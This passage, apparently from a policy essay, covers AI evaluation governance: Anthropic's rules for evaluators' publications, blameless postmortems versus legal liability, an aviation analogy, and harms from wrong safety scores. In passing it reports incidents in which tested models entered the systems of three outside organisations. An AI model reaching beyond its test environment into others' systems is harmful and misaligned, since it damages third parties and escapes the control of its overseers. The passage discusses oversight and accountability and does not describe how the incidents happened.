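Publication rights could even hinder corrections. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and NDTV reports that evaluators in the first tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier. If the approval rule also covers corrections, an evaluator that found a mistake in its own published result would need Anthropic's permission to tell readers about it. Anthropic could avoid this by letting evaluators in every tier correct published results without approval.

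### Blameless review and liability

In July, Anthropic described its approach to the incidents as "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". A blameless review aims to find out how a mistake became possible, so staff can describe their own mistakes without fear of punishment. An engineer who expects to lose her job over an open connection has a reason to close it without telling anyone.

Liability helps the companies whose systems the models entered, because somebody has to pay for their investigations and repairs. Anthropic wrote in July that it was working with two of the three organisations to repair the damage, but did not mention compensation. The possibility of a claim also gives an evaluator, and any insurer that covers it, a financial reason to test the network before the first run.

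Blameless review can conflict with legal liability. If a company expects a lawsuit, a frank account of an error could become the main evidence against it. A company can also use blameless review to avoid assigning responsibility for anything. ISO/IEC 17025 suggests a way around this, since it requires a laboratory to define who must deal with a fault but not to decide who is to blame.

American aviation has long protected people who report violations while also compensating victims. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to find their causes, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Victims' families can still sue, using the facts it gathered and other evidence.

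AI testing could adopt a similar division. An engineer who promptly reported a mistake would face no punishment, while the companies would compensate any outsider whom the test harmed. The evaluator and the developer could agree in their contract how to split the compensation, so that the victim wouldn't have to wait while they argued about the cause. Anyone who concealed a fault or kept using a score they knew was wrong would lose protection.

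This division works less well for wrong scores, because their victims are hard to identify. Suppose a false failure makes a model look safe, the developer releases it, and criminals use it a year later to hack a hospital. To win damages, the hospital might have to prove that the criminals used this model, that a correct score would have delayed the release, and that the delay would have prevented the attack. Few victims could prove all three, so a duty to correct scoring errors would protect people better than a right to sue.
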